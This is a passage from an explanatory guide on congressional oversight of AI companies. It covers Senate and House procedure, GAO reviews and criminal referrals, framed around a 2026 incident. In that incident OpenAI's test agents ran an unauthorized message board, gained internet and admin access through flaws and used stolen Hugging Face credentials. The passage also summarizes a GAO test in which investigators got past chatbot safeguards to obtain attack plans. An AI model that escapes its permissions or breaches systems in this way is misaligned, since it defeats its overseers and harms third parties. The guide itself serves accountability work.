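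- **May 12:** An agent posted the first message on an unauthorized message board.
- **May 26:** The agents gained internet access through a security flaw. At about that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and going online without permission. OpenAI says it did not understand the implications.
- **June 26:** The agents gained administrative access through another flaw.
- **July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after rebuilding the affected service, and the agents quickly restored the message board.
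- **July 10–12:** The agents found and used Hugging Face credentials.
- **July 19:** OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity. They connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

Staff could add the date and recipients of each warning to this timeline. If the person who approved the July tests had read a warning about unmonitored agents in April, it would be hard to believe that nobody understood the implications. If the warnings had gone to a different team, or had concerned a different kind of monitoring, the insider's account would prove less than it first seemed. Investigators have to check for both possibilities, since an insider may know only part of the story or have misunderstood it.

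The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) compared Backpage's public claims about screening advertisements with the company's internal records. Backpage had presented the screening as a way to fight trafficking, but the records showed that an automatic filter deleted words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from advertisements before the site published them. PSI needed the records to establish that the company's public description was misleading.

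Staff have good reason to check their main findings with the company before publishing, because the company may point out a misread log or supply a missing document. The rules of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) don't require this. They let the subject of an investigation in public hearings propose questions for other witnesses, but PSI's members decide whether those questions are asked. A person who believes that evidence or comments at a public hearing damaged their reputation may ask to testify or submit a sworn statement.

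PSI often publishes its report shortly before a hearing, so that members can question executives about specific documents. In its Boeing inquiry, it held a hearing much earlier, while staff were still gathering evidence. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer who alleged that the company had taken shortcuts in assembling the 787, testified on April 17, 2024. Boeing denied the allegation. On June 18, the subcommittee released a staff memorandum that included another employee's allegations, and Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, testified the same day. An early hearing can encourage other insiders to come forward, but it also publicizes claims that staff have not finished checking.

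### Who signs the report

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) must give its members at least ten days to comment on a formal subcommittee report, unless most of the minority members waive that right. A majority must then approve the report. Many well-known PSI reports are instead staff reports, which the majority staff, the minority staff or both can write.

A joint report is usually the most persuasive because staff from both parties have agreed on what the evidence shows, so the company cannot easily dismiss the findings as partisan. In 2011, Carl Levin and Tom Coburn, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI), released a joint report of more than 600 pages on the causes of the financial crisis. Agreement takes time, however, and may require staff to weaken or leave out a disputed conclusion.

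The majority can publish a report on its own, using any material the committee has subpoenaed. Readers will want to know whether the minority disputed the evidence or only the conclusions, and whether either side released the underlying documents.

A minority report usually relies more on what companies and insiders provide voluntarily, but it can still be valuable. In March 2017, Senator Claire McCaskill, then the ranking member of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, asked five opioid manufacturers for records of how they marketed their drugs. In September her staff published a report on one of them, Insys Therapeutics. It drew on a recorded call in which an Insys employee misled the company that decided whether a patient's insurance would cover an Insys drug. Federal prosecutors had already charged several former Insys managers, but McCaskill made convincing evidence of the wrongdoing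 public without issuing a subpoena.

### Testifying under oath

Many committees let the chair decide whether witnesses must take an oath, but the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) requires one from anyone who testifies to facts at a hearing. A sworn witness who willfully states something material that they do not believe to be true commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under 18 U.S.C. § 1621.

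An oath adds little legal risk for a witness, because the false-statements statute carries the same maximum sentence and does not require an oath. Perjury is also harder to prove, because a prosecutor using the perjury statute, § 1621, generally needs either a second witness or independent evidence that supports the first. The oath is still useful because it shows the witness and everyone watching that the testimony is serious.

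An evasive answer is not perjury if it is literally true. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath about his company's bankruptcy when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

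House members seldom have time for many follow-ups in their five minutes of questioning. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) can let its staff question witnesses at hearings, so a lawyer who has spent months reading the test logs can keep asking until the witness gives a clear answer. Witnesses must also submit any prepared statement 48 hours in advance, which gives staff time to check it against the company's records.

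Committees can also jeopardize a perjury case by making a procedural mistake. Senate committees may take testimony with one member present, but House committees need at least two. The Congressional Research Service cites *United States v. Reinecke* (1975), in which the federal appeals court in Washington reversed a perjury conviction because a Senate committee had not published its rule allowing a single senator to take testimony. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) has published its equivalent rule.

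Prosecutions for lying to Congress can fail. In February 2008, the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens told the House Oversight Committee under oath that he had never used steroids or human growth hormone. Prosecutors charged him with perjury, false statements and obstruction, but a jury acquitted him on every count in 2012. An AI executive who lies under oath faces a greater risk if a specific email contradicts the testimony.

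A witness at a congressional hearing has fewer rights than a defendant in a criminal trial. A witness may bring a lawyer and refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but has no right to call or cross-examine other witnesses. The lawyer may advise the witness but may not answer questions for them.

### Questions for the record

After a hearing, members can send a witness written questions, called questions for the record. The committee usually publishes the answers with the transcript. Written questions are useful for technical details that witnesses couldn't provide at the hearing, such as how many tests a company ran without monitoring.

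The company's lawyers usually help draft a witness's written answers to the committee's questions, which tend to be more careful than spoken testimony and often less revealing. The witness is ordinarily not under oath when answering in writing and has no legal duty to reply unless the committee issues a subpoena. A deliberate lie in a written answer could still violate the false-statements statute if the hearing was part of a committee investigation or review.

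### Closed sessions

Committee hearings are normally open, but a committee can exclude the public for certain reasons. A Senate committee may close a session to protect national security or some kinds of confidential business information, but its members must vote on the decision in public. A House committee must take testimony in private if a majority decides that the testimony "may tend to defame, degrade, or incriminate any person."

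A closed session could let an engineer explain how an agent had defeated a security system without teaching other people how to do it. It could also protect an insider who was willing to speak to senators but not in public. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations must keep such testimony secret unless a majority of its members votes to release it. The insider would still have to rely on everyone in the room to keep the secret, and the senators could later vote to release the testimony.

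A witness who wants to testify in private should ask in advance and in writing. Edward Yellin asked the House Un-American Activities Committee to question him in private, and the committee's rules required it to consider whether a public hearing would unjustly injure his reputation. The committee did not properly consider this. Yellin refused to answer questions at the public hearing, and in *Yellin v. United States* (1963) the Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction.

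### Immunity for a witness

A witness who has invoked the Fifth Amendment may still have to testify if Congress obtains a court order under 18 U.S.C. § 6005. The order gives the witness "use immunity," which under section 6002 limits how prosecutors may use the testimony but does not rule out charges.

The judge checks only that Congress followed the procedure, and the attorney general cannot veto the immunity order. For PSI to request immunity for a witness without a vote of the whole Senate, two-thirds of the full Homeland Security Committee would have to approve. That would probably require support from both parties.

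Monica Goodling, a former Justice Department official, invoked the Fifth Amendment in 2007 when Congress wanted to question her about the firing of several US attorneys. The House Judiciary Committee obtained immunity for her, which allowed it to compel her testimony. She testified that May and admitted that she had crossed a line by considering politics in hiring for nonpolitical jobs.

An insider who fears criminal charges for copying confidential files might seek immunity. It covers only criminal cases, so the company could still sue. Before deciding whether immunity is worthwhile, committee staff often ask the insider's lawyer to outline the expected testimony.

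### Can the minority call anyone?

The minority cannot compel anyone to testify (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), but it can invite some witnesses.

Rapallo (2026, *Harvard Journal on Legislation*) lists inviting witnesses among the minority's rights in both chambers. House Rule XI gives the minority at least one day of testimony from witnesses it chooses. A majority of the committee's minority members must request it before the committee finishes its hearing on the subject. The Senate has a similar rule. Committees also commonly let the minority choose at least one witness for an ordinary hearing.

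No House committee was holding a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in when Representative Casar wrote to Speaker Johnson, so Democrats could not use the rule. If a Republican chair had later held a one-day hearing with only OpenAI's executives, the committee's Democrats could have requested a second day and invited the three fired safety researchers. The researchers could have declined, because the rule does not include subpoena power.

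Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee used this right in 2005, during hearings on renewing the Patriot Act, a law that expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks. On June 10 their witnesses criticized the government's treatment of detainees. The Republican chair, James Sensenbrenner, complained that the testimony was off the subject, ended the session abruptly and left while Democrats still wanted to speak. The minority got its witnesses' testimony on the record, but the chair still decided when the hearing ended.

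In January, House Republicans will gain the same right. If a Democratic chair calls the fired researchers to testify, the committee's Republicans could request a day for witnesses who support OpenAI's account.

### The request to Speaker Johnson

Rep. Casar and Delia Ramirez led the letter, which had 19 signatures in total. According to the text Casar's office published, the signers wanted testimony from independent experts as well as the chief executives. They also raised the risk that AI would displace millions of workers. That made the request relevant to more committees, but a hearing on both mass unemployment and a network intrusion would have left less time to establish why OpenAI's monitoring had failed.

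When Stanciuc reported on the letter, there was no sign that Johnson had changed his position, and it is not clear whether he ever replied. On October 28, House Democratic committee leaders tried another approach, asking frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Investigations and Oversight (119th Congress)*. Prompt reports could help investigators request logs before a company deleted them, but the companies had no legal duty to agree.

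### The request for a Homeland Security briefing

Ramirez had more direct access to OpenAI through her subcommittee. On July 31 she and its Republican chair, Andy Ogles, asked for a briefing on how the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and why the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also pointed out in their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) that restrictions meant to prevent the misuse of AI models can stop network defenders from using the models to investigate an attack.

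A briefing was a reasonable first step. Engineers can explain a technical failure more fully in private, and a bipartisan request is harder to dismiss. But a briefing normally produces no public transcript, so outsiders cannot compare what the company says there with what it says later. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats said the two members wanted the briefing as soon as possible. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

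### Sanders's private briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on AI risks for senators of both parties on September 16, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported beforehand that three people would speak for an hour: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI and now a prominent critic of the industry; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program.

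A senator can organize a private briefing like this one without chairing a committee. Such a briefing can give colleagues a common understanding of a subject and persuade some to support a formal inquiry. But it is not a committee proceeding, so it does not create an official hearing record or put a company's executives under oath. Cotra's part of this briefing was the most useful for fact-finding because she had studied the incident itself. An hour was very little time for three speakers and the senators' questions, and public reports contain little about what the senators did with the information.

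### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

Hawley had a stronger position than Casar or Sanders because he chaired a subcommittee. *OpenAI faces Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on September 10, 2026, that he was opening an investigation. He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and supply a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's policies.

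*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted internal communications, technical information and the reasons for executives' decisions. These were much better things to ask for than another general account of the incident. Hawley complained that OpenAI had withheld important details from its published report and given outside auditors too little access. He also called it "reckless" to continue testing after employees noticed the agents misbehaving.

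OpenAI's timeline gives that charge some support, because employees saw in May that an agent had gone online without permission, and the company resumed its tests in July. Whether the decision was reckless depends largely on what the people who approved it knew. The internal communications Hawley requested should show what they knew, and the two employees' reported warnings would be among the most important things to look for.

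Hawley's letter also cited researchers' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Such warnings help explain why Congress might want to regulate AI, but they are not evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew in July.

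The subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so it is an odd place to investigate a computer intrusion. This could matter if Hawley issued a subpoena, because a committee may not compel evidence outside its jurisdiction. He could plausibly argue that the investigation concerns disaster management, because his letter asked what would happen if AI agents broke into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, and a government would have to manage the resulting disaster.

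He could also try to subpoena the documents. *U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census Rules* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record, lets the chair issue a subpoena if the ranking member agrees or does not object within two working days. If the ranking member objects, the members can vote to authorize it.

OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to the report it had already published. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), a company spokesperson said OpenAI had conducted an extensive investigation and described what it was changing. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI met Hawley's deadline, which documents it gave him, or whether he took further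 action.

Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats reorganize the Senate. His successor could continue the inquiry, and Maggie Hassan plans AI hearings in the full committee. PSI could also take over the inquiry. Hawley is a member of PSI, and his letter to OpenAI was dated the same day as Blumenthal's. Under the current rules, a full PSI investigation would need the approval of its senior Republican, which should be easier to get if Hawley also asks for it.

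## Requests to GAO and for records that agencies hold

Congress can sometimes check an insider's disclosure without the company's cooperation. It can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits and investigates for Congress, to look into the subject. It can also ask federal agencies that test, buy or regulate the company's products for information the company has already given them.

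GAO belongs to the legislative branch. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve, but the post is vacant. According to MeriTalk, Orice Williams Brown became acting head in December 2025. GAO issued 671 products in fiscal year 2025 and worked for 90 percent of Congress's full committees. Its 2027 budget request would fund the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, about a tenth fewer than in 2024.

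### Who can ask for a review

Any member may write to the comptroller general to request a review, but GAO's protocols rank the work in this order:

1. Mandates, which are instructions in a statute, a resolution, or a committee or conference report.
2. Requests from the party leaders of either chamber, or from the chair or ranking member of a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction.
3. Requests from individual members.

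GAO (2025) reported a recent average of about 630 requests and mandates a year. About half of its work comes from mandates and the other half from committee leaders' requests, so an individual member with an insider's documents should try to get a committee leader to sign the request.

Chairs and ranking members have the same priority. A ranking member who cannot call a hearing can therefore still get a GAO review.

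GAO usually accepts or declines a request within ten business days. It starts work when staff become available, and designing the work typically takes about three months, according to GAO's *The Report Process*. After the research, agencies may get up to 30 days to comment on a draft, and GAO typically issues the report about two weeks after receiving their comments. The requester can then delay publication by up to 30 days, except for mandated work. The law firm Thompson Coburn estimates that the whole process takes at least several months. GAO's covert test of AI chatbots, published in November 2026, took about ten months. Requesters can ask for a briefing on preliminary findings at any point.

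GAO also considers whether another authority is already investigating. The FTC and California's attorney general have both demanded information from OpenAI, so GAO might decline or narrow a request about the Hugging Face break-in.

GAO does not generally release request letters, but it will usually tell anyone who asks about an ongoing review who requested it and what it covers. The request should therefore describe the subject broadly enough not to identify the insider.

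### What GAO can and cannot see

GAO has strong rights to government records. Under 31 U.S.C. § 716, agencies must give it information about their duties, activities and finances. GAO also evaluates programs and activities the government carries out under existing law (section 717) and can investigate the use of public money (section 712).

If an agency refuses, the comptroller general can send a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and the president, and eventually sue. Exceptions cover some intelligence records and certain documents that the president or the White House budget director certifies as too damaging to release. GAO has rarely tested this power. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case, holding that the comptroller general lacked standing, and GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right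 to sue in 2017.

None of these laws gives GAO a general right to a private company's internal files. Section 716 lets GAO subpoena people outside the government, but only for records that another law or an agreement already entitles it to see. GAO could not subpoena the logs of OpenAI's internal tests just because a senator asked for them.

The main exception is for companies that receive federal money. Contracts that agencies negotiate, rather than award by sealed bid, must generally let GAO examine records directly related to the contract and interview current employees about it. Small purchases are exempt. Federal grants usually give GAO similar access to records about the grant.

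The Supreme Court interpreted GAO's access to contractors' records narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983). Merck had sold drugs to the government at fixed prices, and GAO wanted to examine its costs. The Court allowed access to records of direct costs, such as manufacturing, but not of research, marketing and other general costs that Merck had not allocated to the contracts. An AI developer that sells the government the same model it sells everyone else could argue that its safety testing is also general research.

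Several developers sell to the government. According to GovCon Exec, the General Services Administration added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to a federal purchasing schedule, a list of products that agencies can buy on terms negotiated in advance. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security work. This was an "other transaction," a type of deal exempt from most procurement rules, but the law generally requires such agreements worth more than $5 million to give GAO access to records.

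GAO would have a good claim to records of tests that OpenAI ran on a model it was adapting for the Pentagon. GAO would have a much weaker claim to the logs of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, unless the tests that produced them were also part of the government work. An insider may be one of the few people outside management who know whether those tests were part of that work.

An insider may also have some protection if the company receives federal money. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4712, federal contractors and grant recipients may not retaliate against employees who tell a member of Congress, GAO or an inspector general about certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement of a federal contract and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

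### The covert test of four chatbots

On November 18, 2026, GAO published a report on its tests of whether the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. The work required no access to company files. Senator Maggie Hassan requested it as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, which cannot send bills to either chamber.

According to the published summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Investigators then prompted the platforms without revealing that they worked for GAO.

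The safeguards on all four platforms responded, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. But the investigators got around them with common techniques. In less than 12 hours, each platform had produced a plan that included specific targets and an attack method.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that these experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Mascaro said the investigators found mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged all four plans viable. It acknowledged the information was not new, but said the platforms had turned it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

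The report is good evidence that a determined person could get dangerous help from each of these platforms in spring 2026. GAO ran the test only once on each platform, so the report cannot show how often an attempt would succeed. GAO also warned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. To measure how much the platforms help, researchers would also need to test how well people do the same task with only a search engine.

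GAO withheld some details to prevent misuse and did not reveal which platform produced which plan. Readers therefore cannot use the report to compare the companies' safeguards.

The companies did not offer much of a rebuttal:

- **Anthropic** did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It took the finding seriously but said it could not verify GAO's results.
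- **Google** pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models and said it was still improving them.
- **OpenAI** welcomed the chance to respond and referred to "the work that remains."
- **SpaceXAI**, the maker of Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test. Google's objection is fair, since a test from the spring is weak evidence about a model released in the fall. But the companies' assurances do not show that the same techniques would now fail, and GAO would have to repeat the test to find out.

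In March 2026 August Pfluger, a Republican who chairs a House Homeland Security subcommittee, also sent GAO a letter asking it to review how terrorists could use AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). GAO had already begun that work for Hassan.

### What only an insider could add

GAO did not need the companies' permission to test the four products because anyone could use them. It could not have tested OpenAI's agents this way before they broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them internally.

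Even with a public product, a covert test shows what the safeguards failed to stop, but not why. An insider might know that the company's own testers had found the same weakness months earlier, or that managers had rejected a stronger filter because it would annoy paying customers. An insider might also know what happened after the system suspended an account. The safeguards worked better than the test suggests if a person reviewed the conversation and alerted the police, and worse if nobody looked at it.

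Without such evidence, GAO often has to rely on the companies' own accounts. In an earlier report on generative AI, GAO wrote that commercial developers "state that they monitor use" of their models after release. Congress can learn from this what the companies claim to do, but not whether they do it well.

### Hassan's hearings

Hassan told reporters "we need to act now" and, on the day the report was released, announced plans for a Senate Homeland Security hearing on AI risks and ways to improve safety.

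A committee chair can ask GAO to send a witness to a hearing, so Hassan could have the investigators explain their test before she questions the companies. If an executive replied that GAO had used old models, she could ask when the company fixed the weakness and whether the company knew about it before the test. As chair, she could also subpoena the company's records of its own tests. An insider who can identify those records would be most useful to her staff while they are preparing questions for the hearing.

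### Asking an agency for a company's information

Federal agencies collect a lot of information from companies. A committee can ask an agency for it by letter and subpoena the agency if it refuses. The company may not get a chance to object, because the agency has the documents.

Companies have tried to stop agencies from giving information to Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), Ashland sued to keep the FTC from giving a House subcommittee the company's estimates of natural gas reserves. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Ashland, reasoning that giving information to Congress does not make it public.

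A committee with jurisdiction could ask the FTC for whatever OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in response to the agency's 2026 demands. By law, the FTC would have to notify a company if the request covered information that the company had marked confidential. The company would therefore learn what Congress was looking for, which could help it identify an insider.

The agency may have its own reasons to refuse. The executive branch claims a privilege for internal deliberations before a decision, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it must still release facts that it can reasonably separate from them. An agency would struggle to withhold a model's test scores under this privilege, though it might withhold a memo about how to respond to them. The executive branch also claims a privilege for law enforcement files, especially in open investigations. Committees dispute that claim,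 but it could delay access to the FTC's files on OpenAI.

Classification is more a practical obstacle than a legal one. According to the AI Incident Database, the National Security Agency conducted a classified review of language models in November 2024 and found security concerns about Grok but not about Claude. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive branch maintains that it decides whether a member needs to know something. A committee can offer to read such a review at the agency's secure site.

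Individual members have a weaker position. In a 2017 opinion, the Justice Department maintained that members without authority from a committee or chamber, including ranking members, could not conduct oversight of agencies on Congress's behalf. An agency may still choose to answer their requests.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general is an official who audits and investigates an agency from within. Congress can ask one to look into a disclosure, though the inspector general usually decides whether to do so.

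Inspectors general can subpoena private companies for documents they need to investigate their agencies' programs. Unlike GAO, they do not need a contract that already gives them access. If an insider alleged that OpenAI had misled the Pentagon about a model's reliability, the Pentagon's inspector general could demand the company's internal emails about its reliability tests. An allegation that OpenAI had misled only private customers would normally fall outside that office's authority.

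Inspectors general report to Congress and to the heads of their agencies, but they are not as independent of the president as GAO is. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

### The seven-member rule

Members can sometimes request agency records without a committee vote. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2954, known as the seven-member rule, an executive agency "shall" provide information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, on a matter within their committee's jurisdiction. The rule does not apply to companies, but members can use it to request company information that an agency holds.

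The rule should be a powerful tool for the minority, but since 2023 the House has required the Oversight Committee's chair to be one of the seven. Whether the House can restrict a statutory right this way is debatable. The new House could drop the requirement in January, but that would let the Republican minority use the rule. The Senate has no such restriction, so five senators from the minority can use it.

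It is also unclear whether members can enforce the rule in court. House Democrats used it in 2017 to request records about Donald Trump's lease of a federal building for his Washington hotel. They sued, and in 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington held that they had standing but did not decide whether the law let them bring this kind of suit. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in 2023. The members then dropped it, and the justices vacated the appeals court's decision.

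An agency that ignores a request may therefore face little more than bad publicity. In July 2025, Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security committee used the rule to ask the Justice Department for its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The department missed their August 15 deadline. That November, Congress passed a law requiring the department to publish the files.

### Test results that developers share with the government

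The agency records most relevant to a disclosure about AI safety may be at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had given American and British government researchers access to its models at different stages of development. Rozen and Godoy reported in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests* that the US program later expanded to cover unreleased models from Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

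House Science and Senate Commerce could ask the center for its results, and five senators could try to use the seven-member rule. They would have a strong claim to the center's own reports and to documents that developers had submitted. But if government researchers had only looked at a file on a company's computers, the agency might have nothing to hand over except the researchers' notes.

An insider could compare what Congress obtains with what the company knew, which could reveal more than either set of records alone. For example, if a lab told the government that a model had passed a test but left out five earlier failures, the insider might be able to supply the missing results.

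Developers generally share unreleased models voluntarily, and might share less if a committee published the models' weaknesses. The committee could reduce that risk by reading the results in private and publishing only its conclusions.

### Van Hollen's request

Congress cannot get records from an agency that never received them. According to House Democrats, OpenAI's August reply did not identify any agency that the company had told about the Hugging Face break-in.

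On September 10, 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess the safety and risks of OpenAI's models. He cited the break-in as a reason. Government specialists could probably make better use of detailed technical records than a senator's office, and Congress could later ask the agencies for what they received.

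OpenAI could also share some information with Congress through the Department of Homeland Security without making it public. A federal law restricts public disclosure of certain security information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the department, but it lets the department share that information with congressional committees and GAO. Whether the law would cover OpenAI's test logs is uncertain, because they would have to concern the security of critical infrastructure.

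Van Hollen had no power to compel OpenAI to agree. In its public response to him and Senator Hawley, which ABC News reported, the company did not commit to giving the agencies access.

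## Referrals to prosecutors and agencies

When an insider's documents suggest that an AI company broke the law, a member of Congress can pass them to officials who can issue orders, impose fines, sue or prosecute. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Criminal Referrals by Congress* (2022) defines a criminal referral as a nonbinding communication to the Justice Department that sets out evidence of a possible crime and asks the department to pursue it. Committees, chairs and individual members can send one, usually as a letter with documents attached, and can send similar letters to regulators.

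A referral is easy to confuse with other messages that pass between Congress, insiders and agencies:

- **Contempt certification:** Congress uses this only when someone defies a subpoena, and the full chamber normally votes first. A referral can concern any crime and rarely involves a vote.
- **Formal complaint:** The insider files this directly with an agency. Filing can give the insider legal rights that a lawmaker's letter does not.
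- **Request for a briefing:** The member asks an agency for information. In a referral, the member supplies it.

### What Congress adds

Anyone can send evidence of a crime to the Justice Department. Daniel Richman, a Columbia law professor, told the Indianapolis Business Journal (*Jan. 6 committee's criminal referrals*) that the department would probably take a congressional committee's referral more seriously than others, although it has no greater legal force.

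A committee's referral may include company emails it subpoenaed and testimony from the people who wrote them, which gives prosecutors much more than a tip. If the committee publishes the referral, the Justice Department may have to explain to reporters and voters why it has not acted.

Most referrals don't have to meet a standard of proof. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FBI can open an investigation on evidence that a crime "may have occurred." But prosecutors can more easily use a referral that connects the evidence to each element of an offense. For example, if an executive told PSI that nobody had warned the company about unmonitored tests, a good referral would include the exact question and answer, an email showing that the executive had read a warning, and proof that PSI had properly authorized the investigation. The insider might be the only source of the email.

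Congress cannot make a referral binding, because the Constitution leaves prosecution to the executive branch and a committee's letter is not a law passed by both chambers and presented to the president. A baseless referral may accomplish nothing. In 1941 Representative Martin Dies sent the Justice Department the names of 1,121 federal employees who he said were advocating the overthrow of the government. The attorney general called the accusations "clearly unfounded," according to *Congressional Criminal Referrals Precedents* (2022), a review by Co-Equal, a nonprofit that supports congressional oversight.

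### Which agency can act

Each agency enforces particular laws, so the same documents may interest one agency and be useless to another.

| What the evidence suggests | Who can act | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| The company misled investors | SEC | Securities Exchange Act, 15 U.S.C. § 78j(b) |
| The company discouraged employees from reporting to the SEC | SEC | SEC Rule 21F-17, under 15 U.S.C. § 78u-6 |
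| The company deceived consumers | FTC | FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. § 45 |
| The company exported controlled chips or technology without a license | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4819 |
| The company punished an employee for reporting securities fraud | Labor Department | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1514A |
| The company punished an employee for reporting unsafe working conditions | Labor Department | Occupational Safety and Health Act, 29 U.S.C. § 660(c) |
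| Someone defrauded customers or investors | Justice Department | Wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343 |
| Someone lied to Congress or obstructed its investigation | Justice Department | 18 U.S.C. §§ 1001, 1505 and 1621 |

A member can send the same evidence to several agencies. If a lab told investors and customers that it monitored every test, but its logs showed otherwise, both the SEC and the FTC might have a case. The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, so it already has staff working on the subject (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It seeks an order against the practice, and the company risks fines if it breaks the order.

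The retaliation laws protect insiders only in limited circumstances. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who tells a member of Congress about suspected securities fraud, but it mainly covers publicly traded companies and their contractors. A warning that a model is dangerous is protected only if the employee also reasonably believes that the company is breaking one of the laws the act lists, such as those against fraud. The employee must also complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, or within 30 days under the workplace safety law. A referral from a senator does not pause these deadlines.

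### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. On July 1 they wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for swift enforcement. Whistleblowers also gave a copy of the letter to Senator Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

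Insiders made this formal complaint, so it was not a referral by Grassley. He publicized it and questioned OpenAI, but the SEC already had the evidence and the power to act on it.

The complaint had a strong legal basis if it described the agreements accurately. Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, and it explicitly covers confidentiality agreements. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over such an agreement, even though the SEC knew of no employee whom KBR had silenced. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The rule would have applied to OpenAI even though it was private and even if it had never enforced its terms.

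No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated and found no violation, or it may never have investigated.

Filing with the SEC could give the whistleblowers rights that they would not get by going to Congress. The SEC pays awards of 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and a whistleblower can file anonymously through a lawyer. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the award program, cover only people who have reported to the SEC.

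An insider who wants to go to both Congress and the SEC may lose the right to an SEC award if they give evidence only after congressional investigators ask for it. If they volunteer the information to Congress first, they have 120 days to submit it to the SEC and still have it treated as if it had arrived on the earlier date.

### How often referrals lead to charges

Co-Equal found that the Justice Department had indicted 37 percent of 183 people and organizations that committees or members had referred since 1922. The figure is only a rough guide. Many referral letters never become public, so famous cases are probably overrepresented. The list also leaves out Dies's 1,121 names, which would have lowered the rate to about 5 percent. Prosecutors might have charged some of these people even without a referral from Congress.

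The list seems to contain at least one significant error. It marks the 1994 referral of the tobacco industry, which named 33 people and companies, as leading to a criminal prosecution, but the main result was a civil lawsuit. If the 37 percent includes all 33, counting them as not indicted lowers the rate to about 19 percent.

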